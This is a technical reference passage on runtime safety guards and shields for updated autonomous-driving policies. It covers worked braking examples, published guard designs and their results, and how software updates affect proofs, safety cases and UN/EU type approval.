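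In the car-following example, the policy is the complex controller, and the simple one might do nothing but brake at 6 m/s² until the gap stops shrinking. Suppose the car is closing on a van at 8 m/s and the brakes take half a second to respond. The simple controller then needs 9.3 metres, of which 4 are for the delay and 5.3 for the braking. If the policy commands the car to hold its speed for another tenth of a second when the gap is 20 metres, 19.2 metres would remain, so the command passes. At a gap of 10 metres, the same command would leave only 9.2 metres, so the simple controller takes over.

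This suits an adaptive policy because the safety argument depends on the simple controller, the decision module and the sensors, which don't have to change when the policy does. But the decision module has to switch at the right moment, and a single time-to-collision (TTC) threshold isn't enough to determine when that is.

### Why a fixed threshold doesn't ensure recovery

The guard in the running example intervenes at a TTC of 1.5 seconds, and the braking it then needs depends on the closing speed. The table assumes that the vehicle ahead holds its speed. The last column gives the lowest TTC at which the guard could intervene and still avoid a collision, with a half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s².

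| Closing speed | Gap at 1.5 s | Braking needed at once | Braking needed after 0.5 s | Latest workable TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 1.7 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 0.9 s |
| 8 m/s | 12 m | 2.7 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 1.2 s |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 6.7 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 2.2 s |

At 20 m/s, the guard intervenes too late. After the delay, the vehicle would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is at or beyond the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. At 5 m/s, the guard intervenes more than half a second before it has to. Raising the TTC threshold to 2.2 seconds would fix the late intervention at 20 m/s but make the guard intervene even earlier at 5 m/s. It would also fail on a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², where the guard must intervene at a TTC of at least 3 seconds when the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s.

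### Recoverable sets

A better guard checks whether the car can still recover. A set of states is invariant if, from every state in it, at least one available action keeps the car inside the set, whatever other road users do within stated bounds. If the set also contains no unsafe states, a car inside it can stay safe indefinitely. We call such a set recoverable.

If the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the car's brakes respond at once, a state is recoverable when the gap is at least the closing speed squared divided by twice the available braking deceleration. For a closing speed of 20 m/s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², that is 33.3 metres. If the car brakes fully for one second from that gap, the gap shrinks by 17 metres and the closing speed falls to 14 m/s. The remaining 16.3 metres is the minimum gap for 14 m/s, so the state is still recoverable.

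When the vehicle ahead can change speed, engineers can work backwards from collisions to find the states the car must avoid. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) do this for adaptive cruise control in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*. They start with the unsafe states and add every state from which the vehicle ahead could force the car into an unsafe state in the next step, whatever the car does. They then repeat the process with the enlarged set.

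For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 5 metres from a stationary queue, hasn't hit anything. After half a second of braking at 6 m/s², it is 0.75 metres from the queue and moving at 7 m/s, and it can't avoid a collision in the next half second. The first pass therefore marks this later state as unrecoverable, and the second pass marks the original state. The states that are never marked form the largest possible safe set. In practice, the calculation stops after a finite number of passes. If it hasn't converged by then, the result may include states that a further pass would have removed.

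At each step, the guard selects the acceleration closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the car in the safe set for every movement of the vehicle ahead that the model allows. The model assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 1.5 m/s², a bound taken from a standard city driving cycle, and that the car itself never brakes harder than 3 m/s². The guarantee therefore does not cover a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s².

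### Five written rules for a neural driver

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added a guard to TFv6, a neural network that drives from camera, lidar and radar data. "Neuro-symbolic" here means that written rules check a neural network's output. The guard leaves the network unchanged and works in three stages:

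- **Read:** the guard collects the objects the network has detected, its labelled overhead map of the scene, the radar returns and the path it plans to take.
- **Reason:** five rules each turn this information into one limit. Four of them limit throttle and braking, to deal with obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth limits steering at speed.
- **Restrict:** the guard picks the command closest to the network's proposal that respects all five limits.

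The throttle and brake command ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). For a red light, the rule first calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop, √(2bd), where *b* is a conservative braking rate and *d* is the distance to the stop line minus a buffer. It then subtracts the current speed and divides the difference by a scaling constant.

Suppose the braking rate is 4 m/s², the distance 32 metres and the constant 8 m/s. The safe speed is 16 m/s. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the limit is (16 − 20) / 8 = −0.5, so the car must use at least half its braking. A proposal of 0.3 becomes −0.5, while a proposal of −0.8 passes unchanged.

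At exactly 16 m/s, the limit would be zero, so the car could coast even though it already needs to brake at 4 m/s² to stop in time. The rule therefore relies on the buffer and on the car's ability to brake harder than the calculation assumes.

The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS and considers only objects near the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for every parked vehicle. One check combines camera detections with radar speeds. Another uses radar alone and can detect objects that the camera system doesn't recognise. In one test, the network drove towards a painted wall as if it were open road, and the guard intervened.

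#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar scenes

The team tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but only one uses objects and layouts familiar from training. The team ran each route three times. The driving score measures progress with deductions for infractions, and the success rate is the share of routes completed without infractions.

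| Routes | Driving score, guard off | Driving score, guard on | Success, guard off | Success, guard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90.2 | 86.7 | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar | 79.5 | 80.0 | 70.7% | 81.3% |

With the guard on, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The drop in vehicle collisions is about four runs in 300, which could easily be chance. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves but took the unguarded figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Some of the improvement may therefore come from differences between the runs, though they attribute all of it to the guard.

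The guard made the car much slower. The share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car. The benchmark counted this as a timeout, but on a real road, stopping in an oncoming lane could cause a crash.

The guard is meant to keep the vehicle able to stop, provided that perception reports the hazard and the braking estimates are right. Much of its information comes from the network it supervises, so an update that makes the network miss more pedestrians would also weaken the pedestrian rule. The guard would then intervene less often, making the problem harder to notice. Radar protects against some of these failures, but the radar check covers only obstacles along the path the network plans.

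### A shield that learns how well the brakes work

A guard can avoid relying on the policy by using its own model of the vehicle, but a cautious model makes the vehicle drive slowly. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a cautious model and relaxes it as measurements come in. Much like Simplex, its shield has a monitor that checks each action and a fallback that replaces rejected ones. It also estimates unknown quantities during operation.

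Their basic example is a train that must stop before a fixed point *e*. Its position is *x*, its speed *v*, its maximum acceleration *A* and its braking *B*, and the controller acts at least every *T* seconds. The monitor allows acceleration only if

x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / 2B ≤ e

In words, the train must be able to accelerate until the next check and still stop before *e*. An expert proves once that a train obeying this condition never passes *e*, using a logic designed for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses the actions it proposes, so it holds for any controller, including one still learning. SafeAdapt's proof, by contrast, is about the policy's own parameters.

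The adaptive version allows for brakes that don't respond exactly as commanded. The true acceleration is θ times the command plus an offset φ, and the shield has only a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s commands braking of 6 m/s². If θ could be as low as 0.6 and φ as high as 0.6, the guaranteed braking is only 0.6 × 6 − 0.6 = 3 m/s², and the shield requires 150 metres for stopping. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.8 and 0.3, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.5 m/s² and the required distance falls to 100 metres.

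Each new bound has a small chance of being wrong because the measurements are noisy. The shield starts with a total allowed probability of error, such as one in a million, and deducts from it with every estimate. When none is left, the bounds stay as they are. To prevent the learning system from picking favourable measurements, the shield makes it choose which ones to combine before seeing their values and doesn't let it reuse them in later control cycles.

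The main theorem is that the system stays safe with probability at least one minus the allowance if the real environment fits the model. Feng and colleagues tested this in simulation. The table shows averages, and higher returns are better. "Fixed" means the same shield without the estimates.

| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed | Return, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
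| Train on one hilly line | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied lines, irregular slopes | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied lines, noisy sensors | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No crashes occurred with either shield, during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed one and added at most 15% to computing time during training.

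None of the tasks involves road traffic, which would be harder to model because other vehicles brake and change lanes, while a train's stopping point is fixed. For a car, the model would need bounds on how other drivers behave, and the proof would hold only while they stayed within those bounds. The proof also treats the vehicle's position and speed as known, so it doesn't cover cases where a camera misses a motorcycle. In the braking example, θ and φ are constant and their bounds can only get tighter. If the road turned wet halfway through a trip, the shield would still use braking measurements from the dry road.

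The error allowance also adds up across a fleet. Four of the five tasks allowed an error probability of one in ten million per episode. At that level, a fleet of 1,000 cars each making 20 trips a day would add 0.2 percentage points a day. After 500 days, the total would reach 100%, and the theorem would no longer give any confidence that every trip had been safe.

### Correcting a policy only where it can recover

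Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, define the feasible set as the states from which the existing policy would keep the car safe forever on its own. They use "recoverable" in a narrower sense than above, for states outside the feasible set from which different actions could bring the car safely back into it.

The method adds a correction to the policy's output only in recoverable states. Two neural networks estimate which set the car is in. One gives a feasibility score, *F*, and the other a recoverability score, *G*, which is higher when the car can return sooner. The correction switches on when *F* falls below 0.3 and *G* is at least 0.1, and it stays on until *F* rises above 0.9. The two thresholds for *F* keep the correction from switching on and off repeatedly near a single value.

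In one scenario, a car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle entered its path from the side. The original policy braked, and the two vehicles collided. The edited policy sped up in three short bursts and cleared the other vehicle by 0.53 metres. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two bursts, the car crashed.

They then tested 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, counting a scenario as unsafe if the car collided or left the drivable area:

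| | Safe with the correction | Unsafe with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe without it** | 1,451 | 13 |
| **Unsafe without it** | 117 | 127 |

The headline 48% reduction in safety incidents refers to the 117 of 244 unsafe scenarios that the correction repaired. The correction also caused 13 new failures, so the total fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of 43%. Retraining the whole policy on the same unsafe scenarios with conventional reinforcement learning was far worse, because it repaired 45.5% of them but made 593 previously safe scenarios unsafe.

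Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe if every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or the recoverable set. The proof assumes that both sets are known exactly and that each action has only one possible result, so it doesn't allow for unpredictable drivers. The tested system replaces the exact sets with networks trained on simulations of limited length, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, as the 13 new failures suggest.

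Both sets are defined relative to one policy, so an update causes a further problem. If a candidate brakes later than the incumbent, it can handle fewer states, and an *F* score trained on the incumbent may leave the correction off when the candidate needs it. The team would have to retrain and retest the correction after every update. Feng and colleagues' shield avoids this because its model doesn't include the policy.

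### What companies say about their onboard checks

The most detailed company account is *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which describes a layer that any driving software could use. Each road user has a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while following the road or holding its course. The car's claimed set is the space it could pass through during this procedure, from the gentlest braking the procedure allows to the hardest that is physically possible. Before two claimed sets overlap, each road user has to carry out its safety procedure or do something at least as good.

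If two cars approach each other at 20 m/s and each can stop in 40 metres, both must start braking when they are 80 metres apart. If one car follows another, only the car behind has to act, because braking by the car in front would increase the overlap.

The principle proposed by Nistér and colleagues guarantees that no collisions occur if everyone follows it. If others don't, it guarantees only that the car doesn't make the situation more dangerous. To allow for perception errors, the calculation uses the worst values within the confidence intervals for distance and speed. It also assumes that a road user could be hidden around a blind corner. Three separate perception systems can also vote on which actions are acceptable. The mathematics leaves out reaction time, so the system's developers have to add a margin for it.

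A layer separate from the Safety Force Field handles right of way, so a mistake about a traffic light can't switch off collision avoidance. The drawback is that the Safety Force Field alone allows a car to stop in the middle of a junction, because its rules always permit standing still.

In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA currently describes the same general design, with independent safety checks alongside its Alpamayo driving model. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an AI system that handles the whole driving task runs in parallel with a "classical safety stack".

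Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The layer is built with AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, unlike the simple controller in Simplex, so updates to it need their own gate.

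It is also unclear how independent the layer is from the driver. Waymo explained in 2025 that one part of its foundation model generates both the trajectories and the signals for validating them, and that the software in the car mirrors this structure. If the layer relies on those signals, one faulty update could affect both the driver and the layer that checks it. Waymo publishes no figures on how often the layer intervenes.

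Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, which has the longest record of testing. The argument for a separate check is sound in principle, but these accounts give outsiders little evidence of how well any particular check works.

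### Needless interventions and conflicting rules

An intervention is needless if the policy would have stayed safe without it. Some needless interventions are only uncomfortable, but others create a new danger. Suppose the guard brakes the car to a stop from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² while another vehicle follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the following driver takes one second to react, that vehicle travels 30 metres before it starts braking, so it hits the car even if it then brakes equally hard.

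In Guan and Li's results, the correction switched on in 5.81% of the scenarios that the original policy handled safely, or about 85 of them. In the rest, the car drove exactly as before, so all 13 new failures should be among those 85. That means roughly one in seven of these corrections led to a collision or took the car off the drivable area.

One remedy is to predict what the policy will do before overriding it. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a guard simulates possible futures under the current policy and under alternative actions, and intervenes only if an alternative looks clearly safer. The paper compares it with a guard that assumes the worst case, using a reachable set that covers everything nearby vehicles could do. Both guards supervised the same car-following policy over about 7,200 km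 of simulated motorway traffic that was deliberately aggressive.

| Result | Reachable-set guard | Policy-adaptive guard |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 1,000 km | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Hard braking events | 687 | 28 |
| Lane changes | 5.8 | 339.8 |
| Collisions | 66 | 43 |

The adaptive guard intervened about half as often, and the car had a third fewer collisions. It mostly changed lanes instead of braking, which requires reliable information about the neighbouring lanes.

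Rules can also conflict. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard applies the strictest limit. This always gives an answer, because four of the rules can only demand more braking and full braking satisfies them all, but none of the rules accounts for the vehicle behind. The Safety Force Field instead always allows a car to carry out its safety procedure, even when vehicles close by on both sides may leave it no good way to swerve.

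The conflict is harder in Guan and Li's red-light scenario, because the correction made the car speed up as it approached the light. Their definition of "unsafe" includes only collisions and leaving the drivable area, so running the light wouldn't have counted. In the car-following example, the speed limit could likewise prevent the car from accelerating out of the way of a merging lorry. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit takes priority. It seems reasonable to let the car break the speed limit to avoid a collision, but only while the danger lasts, and the guard should log every exception.

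### Can a guard hide a worsening policy?

The main objection to runtime guards is that they can hide a decline in the driving policy. Suppose the incumbent needs the guard in 1 of every 1,000 cut-ins and the candidate needs it in 20, and the guard fails to prevent a collision in 1 of every 20 attempts. With the guard on, the candidate would crash in about 1 of every 1,000 cut-ins on the road, 20 times as often as the incumbent, but it would still have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test cut-ins without a crash.

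Learning can make a policy more dependent on the guard that corrects its unsafe actions. In Li and colleagues' method for adaptive cruise control, the policy proposes an action, the guard corrects it if necessary, and the learning algorithm credits the reward to the original proposal. They chose this design so that the policy would explore all actions, which may help it find a better solution. But if a dangerous proposal earns a good reward because the guard always corrects it, training doesn't discourage the policy from making it again. A policy that drives safely with the guard on could therefore be dangerous whenever the guard fails.

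Engineers can track how often a policy needs correction by counting the guard's interventions, which are far more common than crashes. In Cao and colleagues' tests in aggressive traffic, the reachable-set guard intervened 96.3 times per 1,000 km, while the car had 9.2 collisions over the same distance. A change in the intervention rate should therefore become apparent in roughly a tenth of the distance needed to detect a similar proportional change in the collision rate.

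Intervention rates are comparable between versions of a policy only for the same guard in the same mix of traffic. Cao and colleagues also tested the reachable-set guard with a second policy, one that changes lanes as a human driver might. The guard intervened 167.7 times per 1,000 km, up from 96.3 with the first policy, and collisions rose from 66 to 106 over a similar distance. But when the team adjusted the results to represent ordinary traffic, the second policy had fewer collisions, 2.2 per million kilometres compared with 4.1. They attribute this to its choice of emptier lanes.

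The guard's intervention rate can hold steady while driving becomes less safe, because the car may leave smaller margins, as the candidate does in the van scenario, without ever triggering the guard. If the guard shares the policy's perception, an update that makes the car miss more hazards can lower the rate. Engineers should therefore also record how close the car comes to the guard's threshold and compare the guard's log with later analysis of the sensor recordings.

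### Testing with the guard on and off

The gate can avoid most of the masking problem by comparing the two versions of the policy with the guard off, then repeating the tests with the guard on. The first run shows whether the candidate respects the limits by itself, and the second shows how the complete system behaves.

Comparing the two runs of each scenario gives four possible results, as in the table of Guan and Li's scenarios:

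| Guard off | Guard on | What it means for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Check for needless interventions and smaller margins |
| Fail | Pass | The candidate depends on the guard |
| Pass | Fail | The guard causes the failure and needs repair |
| Fail | Fail | Neither the candidate nor the guard can handle the scenario |

If the incumbent passes a scenario with the guard off and the candidate passes it only with the guard on, the gate should count a pass-to-fail case. A test with the guard on would show both policies passing. Whether a proof about the guard could ever justify accepting such a candidate depends on what the proof still covers after the update.

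The third result matters most when the guard is tied to a particular policy, as Guan and Li's correction is. An update can make such a guard harmful even if the new policy drives better. The team should therefore test the exact versions of the policy and guard that will run together in the car, and treat a change to either as a new candidate.

Ordinary scenarios may trigger the guard too rarely to test it properly, especially if the policy is good. Engineers can replace some of the policy's commands with bad ones, such as full throttle towards stopped traffic, and check that the guard stops the car in time. They should repeat these tests with delayed brakes, reduced grip and missing detections, because a guard that works only with perfect information may fail in the same situations as the policy.

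## What a certificate covers after the policy changes

"Certified" can mean that someone has proved a theorem about a component, that a company has assembled a safety argument for the whole vehicle, or that an authority has given legal permission to sell or operate it. An update can undermine one of these without affecting another, so calling an updated car "still certified" means little unless its maker specifies which one.

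### Three meanings of certification

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. The proof is still valid after an update, but its assumptions may no longer describe the car well.

The certified parameter region for car following, for example, allowed any time gap from 1.8 to 2 seconds and any braking from 4 to 6 m/s². It was certified for an emergency in which both cars were travelling at 30 m/s, and the worst combination left 1.5 metres to spare. Suppose an update leaves both parameters alone but raises the cruising speed to 33 m/s, just under a limit of 120 km/h. If both cars are travelling at that speed, the worst combination has 150.2 metres in which to stop and needs 152.6, so the cars collide. The parameters are still inside the region and the proof is still correct, but it only covers emergencies at 30 m/s.

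A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that the car can follow traffic safely on dry motorways, supported by narrower claims, such as that the gate's scenarios resemble real traffic and that the guard brakes in time. A proof can be part of the evidence, alongside test results and engineering judgement. After an update, some of that evidence describes a policy that no longer drives the car. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' explanation of its new rules, the *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), describes a safety case as something manufacturers must refine throughout the system's life. The department also deleted the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case.

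A legal approval can end even if nothing in the car changes, because it is a decision by an authority. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised driving software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver stays responsible. Several other countries followed. An EU committee may vote on 15 December on whether to allow the software across the EU. If it rejects the software, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and countries that relied on it would have to withdraw theirs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

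The Tesla case also shows that an approved system can fail a stricter gate. Drivers could originally set the software to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%, and a compromise with Germany reduced this to 10%. On a road with a limit of 120 km/h, the 10% margin still allows 132 km/h, while the example speed rule earlier in this reference allowed at most 122 km/h, and only for a second at a time.

The word has another meaning in American rules, where the manufacturer often certifies its own product. California's application, for example, includes a signed statement that the company has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe.

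### Three boundaries in the car-following example

The gate's time-to-collision (TTC) limit is 3 seconds and the guard's is 1.5, so when the TTC is between these limits, the car has broken the gate's limit but the guard does nothing.

A further boundary encloses the conditions in which the guard's intervention works. Let *w* be the closing speed, *τ* the TTC at which the guard acts, *ρ* its delay and *b* its braking. The gap is then wτ. The car uses wρ of it before braking starts and w²/2b while braking. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the guard prevents a collision only when

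w ≤ 2b(τ − ρ)

For a guard that acts at 1.5 seconds, this gives:

| Road and delay | Braking | Highest closing speed the guard can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 12 m/s |
| Wet, 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s |
| Dry, 0.8 s | 6 m/s² | 8.4 m/s |
| Wet, 0.8 s | 4 m/s² | 5.6 m/s |

Ideally these boundaries would nest, so that the guard would not need to act in any state that satisfies the gate, and could still prevent a collision from any state in which it has not yet acted. The first condition holds at any speed, because a TTC above 3 seconds is also above 1.5. The second fails once the closing speed exceeds 12 m/s, as in the earlier example of a car closing at 20 m/s.

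An incumbent policy that always slows down early may never expose this gap. The safety case should therefore state the 12 m/s limit. Otherwise, a team could approve a candidate against the gate's limit and keep the guard's certificate without noticing that it depended on how the old policy drove.

### Does a certified guard let the policy change freely?

A guard's certificate covers a new policy only if the assumptions behind its proof still hold. Much of the appeal of the Simplex architecture was that the policy could change freely, because if a guard replaces every dangerous command, only the guard needs a certificate. The proof behind Feng and colleagues' shield does hold for any controller under its assumptions, but a new policy can affect several of them.

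Suppose the car is on a motorway, passing a lane of slow traffic moving at 10 m/s. The incumbent slows to 20 m/s as it passes, while the candidate has learned to save time by continuing at 30 m/s. A driver then pulls out of the slow lane, leaving a TTC of 1.5 seconds, and the guard brakes at once, in exactly the same way under either policy. With the incumbent, the initial closing speed is 10 m/s and the car avoids the other vehicle by 1.7 metres. With the candidate, the initial closing speed is 20 m/s and the car hits the other vehicle at a closing speed of almost 13 m/s.

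The gate may not detect the difference either. The other driver's manoeuvre takes TTC below 3 seconds whatever the car does, so a well-designed gate wouldn't count that moment against either version. The gate would need a separate limit on speed when passing slow traffic.

Whether new states are a problem depends on how the team showed that the guard works. Tests cover the kinds of situation that arose in them, which probably resemble those the incumbent met. A proof based on a recoverable set covers every state in that set, including states the incumbent never visited. A guard with such a proof, if it allowed for sudden cut-ins, would have slowed the car to below 30 m/s before it reached the queue, even if the candidate proposed 30 m/s.

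Even a proved guard depends on its hardware and surroundings. An update can change these in ways that have little to do with the policy's decisions:

- A larger network on the same computer may delay the guard. Raising the delay from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds reduces the closing speed it can handle from 12 to 8.4 m/s.
- A new perception model may miss vehicles that the guard needs to know about.
- A policy that keeps driving in rain, where the old one would have stopped, takes the guard onto roads where it can handle only 8 m/s.

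More frequent interventions are another problem, because evidence about a guard usually concerns its failure rate per intervention. If an update makes the guard intervene 50 times as often, the fleet can expect 50 times as many failures, even though each intervention is as reliable as before.

A guard's certificate also covers only the harm the guard is designed to prevent. In the incidents that led to the school bus recall, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped buses, but no collision resulted. A guard that checked only for collisions would have had nothing to correct.

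A team with a proved guard can justify changing the policy without repeating the proof, as long as it checks the guard's assumptions again with the new policy. The gate should include those checks. In the car-following example, they would cover the closing speeds the candidate reaches, the guard's delay under the new computing load, the number of interventions and the conditions in which automated driving can be engaged.

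A proof about the guard could therefore justify accepting a candidate that passes a scenario only when the guard is on, if the proof covers the limit that the candidate broke and the safety case allows for the extra interventions. It can't justify accepting the candidate whose TTC fell to 2.5 seconds, because the guard doesn't enforce the 3-second limit.

### Changes that should reopen the safety case

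Reopening a safety case doesn't mean writing it again. The team traces which claims relied on whatever has changed, and then renews the evidence for those claims. This is the change list for the car-following example:

| Change | Claim to check again |
|---|---|
| Policy parameters, code or training data | The car stays within the gate's limits and is no worse than before |
| Perception software or sensors | The guard receives accurate information in time |
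| Onboard computer or its workload | The guard responds within 0.5 seconds |
| Brakes, tyres, load or vehicle model | The car can brake at 6 m/s² |
| Roads, speeds, weather or hours of operation | The test scenarios resemble the driving to come |
| The guard's rules or thresholds | The guard works with this policy |
| The gate's limits, scenarios or simulator | An earlier pass still counts as a pass |
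| The reward or limits used in learning | Future candidates resemble those already studied |

The change in the last row is easy to overlook because it may not affect the car on the road. But if the team doubles the reward for shorter journeys, the next twenty candidates may all follow other vehicles more closely, and the failure rate of earlier candidates is no longer a guide to theirs.

Two further triggers can occur without any change by the manufacturer. The driving environment can change, such as through a new traffic law or a new kind of vehicle on the road. Evidence from vehicles in service can also contradict a claim in the safety case.

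UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, deals with the second trigger through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For a claim that the guard rarely has to intervene, the indicator could be interventions per 1,000 cut-ins. Crossing the threshold puts the claim in doubt even if nobody has crashed. UL 4600 also requires developers to analyse how changes affect the safety case. It sets no minimum TTC or acceptable crash rate, so its value depends on how honestly a company chooses its claims and thresholds.

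The choice of indicator also matters. TTC is a useful warning, but a steady average TTC after an update is weak evidence that nothing has got worse. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an October 2026 paper in which the European Commission tested indicators on an American driving data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and TTC scored 0.832. The score is the chance that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so TTC would rank about one pair in six wrongly.

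ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends the same approach to machine learning. It covers the requirements for the AI component, the data used to train and test it, the safety argument, and monitoring and reassessment once the vehicle is in use. When a driving policy is retrained, the data are part of the change, so two candidates with identical code need separate evidence if they learned from different recordings. Neither document is law by itself. California, for example, leaves manufacturers to choose their standards and explain how they applied them.

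Regulators can also reopen a safety case by changing the rules. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, 2022), from the British transport research company TRL, proposes a procedure for changing Britain's planned assurance scheme. It doesn't cover updates to a vehicle's software. The six steps are to plan the change, assess its effects, review it, test it, implement it and monitor it until it has settled in. Each change has an owner who prepares the case for it, and a change manager and a board then decide on it.

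Perren notes that adding one scenario to the official test set might require manufacturers to revalidate all the others and take vehicles out of service while they do so. A rushed redesign to meet a new requirement could also make the driving worse. Perren would allow a lighter procedure for minor changes but warns that it leaves less of an audit trail. The same trade-off applies to a company's own gate, where somebody has to decide whether an update is minor before anyone has tested it.

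### Which changes need notice or approval

Under most laws, a candidate policy is assessed on whether it still matches what the authority approved, not on whether it is as safe as the incumbent. The laws differ in who makes that assessment.

#### UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates

This regulation has been in force since January 2021 and applies in countries that have adopted it, including EU members and Japan. It defines a software update as a package that brings software to a new version, including a change to configuration parameters, so a retrained network or a new following-distance setting counts as an update.

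The manufacturer first needs a software update management system, a set of procedures that the approval authority audits and certifies for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer has to assess and record whether the update affects an approved system or changes a value used in the approval. If it does either, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update and keep the records.

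Whether an updated policy needs an extension depends largely on what the approval documents specify. A candidate that keeps a following gap of 1.5 seconds clearly needs one if the documents specify 2 seconds. But if they specify only that the car keeps a safe distance, the manufacturer could conclude that nothing relevant has changed. The regulation contains no driving test that would determine whether an extension is needed.

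It also has no separate procedure for a car that changes its own parameters, since it assumes that someone prepares a package and sends it out. The UN working party on automated vehicles discussed this in 2022. *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022) reports that OICA, the carmakers' association, supported the working party's view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval. Under that view, a car that learns every night would have a new version to approve every night, which is hard to reconcile with any existing approval procedure.

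#### The UN rules for automated driving

Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping rule whose cut-in formula appeared earlier, is in force. It requires a manufacturer to notify the authority of modifications to the approved vehicle type, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one.

A much broader regulation, No. 185, is not yet law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved it, along with a parallel global technical regulation. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The parallel text differs in that countries may write it into their own laws.

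The new rules rely less on fixed tests than the lane-keeping rule does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on pass marks. This suits software that changes often, because the manufacturer can add new evidence to the safety case. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments on NHTSA RFC Re UNECE ADS GTR* (2026) supports the approach for that reason, arguing that safety can't depend on documents a company writes once.

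According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the UN working group's draft guidance explains the requirements without adding obligations. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed explicitly linking problems found in service to corrective action and a review of the approval. Japan asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision or to find the cause of an accident. The same difficulty affects updates, since retraining a single model may change both perception and following distance. When separate modules handle these functions, engineers can at least argue that a change to one doesn't affect the other.

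#### EU approval

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's own rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. An amended version from March 2026 is in force. The original text covers vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking.

An approval applies to a vehicle type, and vehicles belong to the same type if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as the "system characteristics and design" of the automated driving system. A new sensor layout would seem to create a new type. It is much less clear whether retraining the same network on new data does, even if the car then drives quite differently.

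The manufacturer also gives the approval-relevant software an identification number. Under Regulation No. 156, this number must change when a modification leads to an extension or a new approval. Two cars can therefore share a number but run different parameters if the manufacturer judged that the difference didn't affect the approval. The number is too coarse for a gate's log, which must record an exact fingerprint of each file.

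The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, whereas the gate compares the candidate with the incumbent. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes over some distance, the incumbent has 2 and the candidate would have 6. The candidate would crash three times as often as the version it replaces, but its risk would not be unreasonable under the regulation. A company that used the legal definition as its pass mark could approve a long series of updates that each made its cars less safe.

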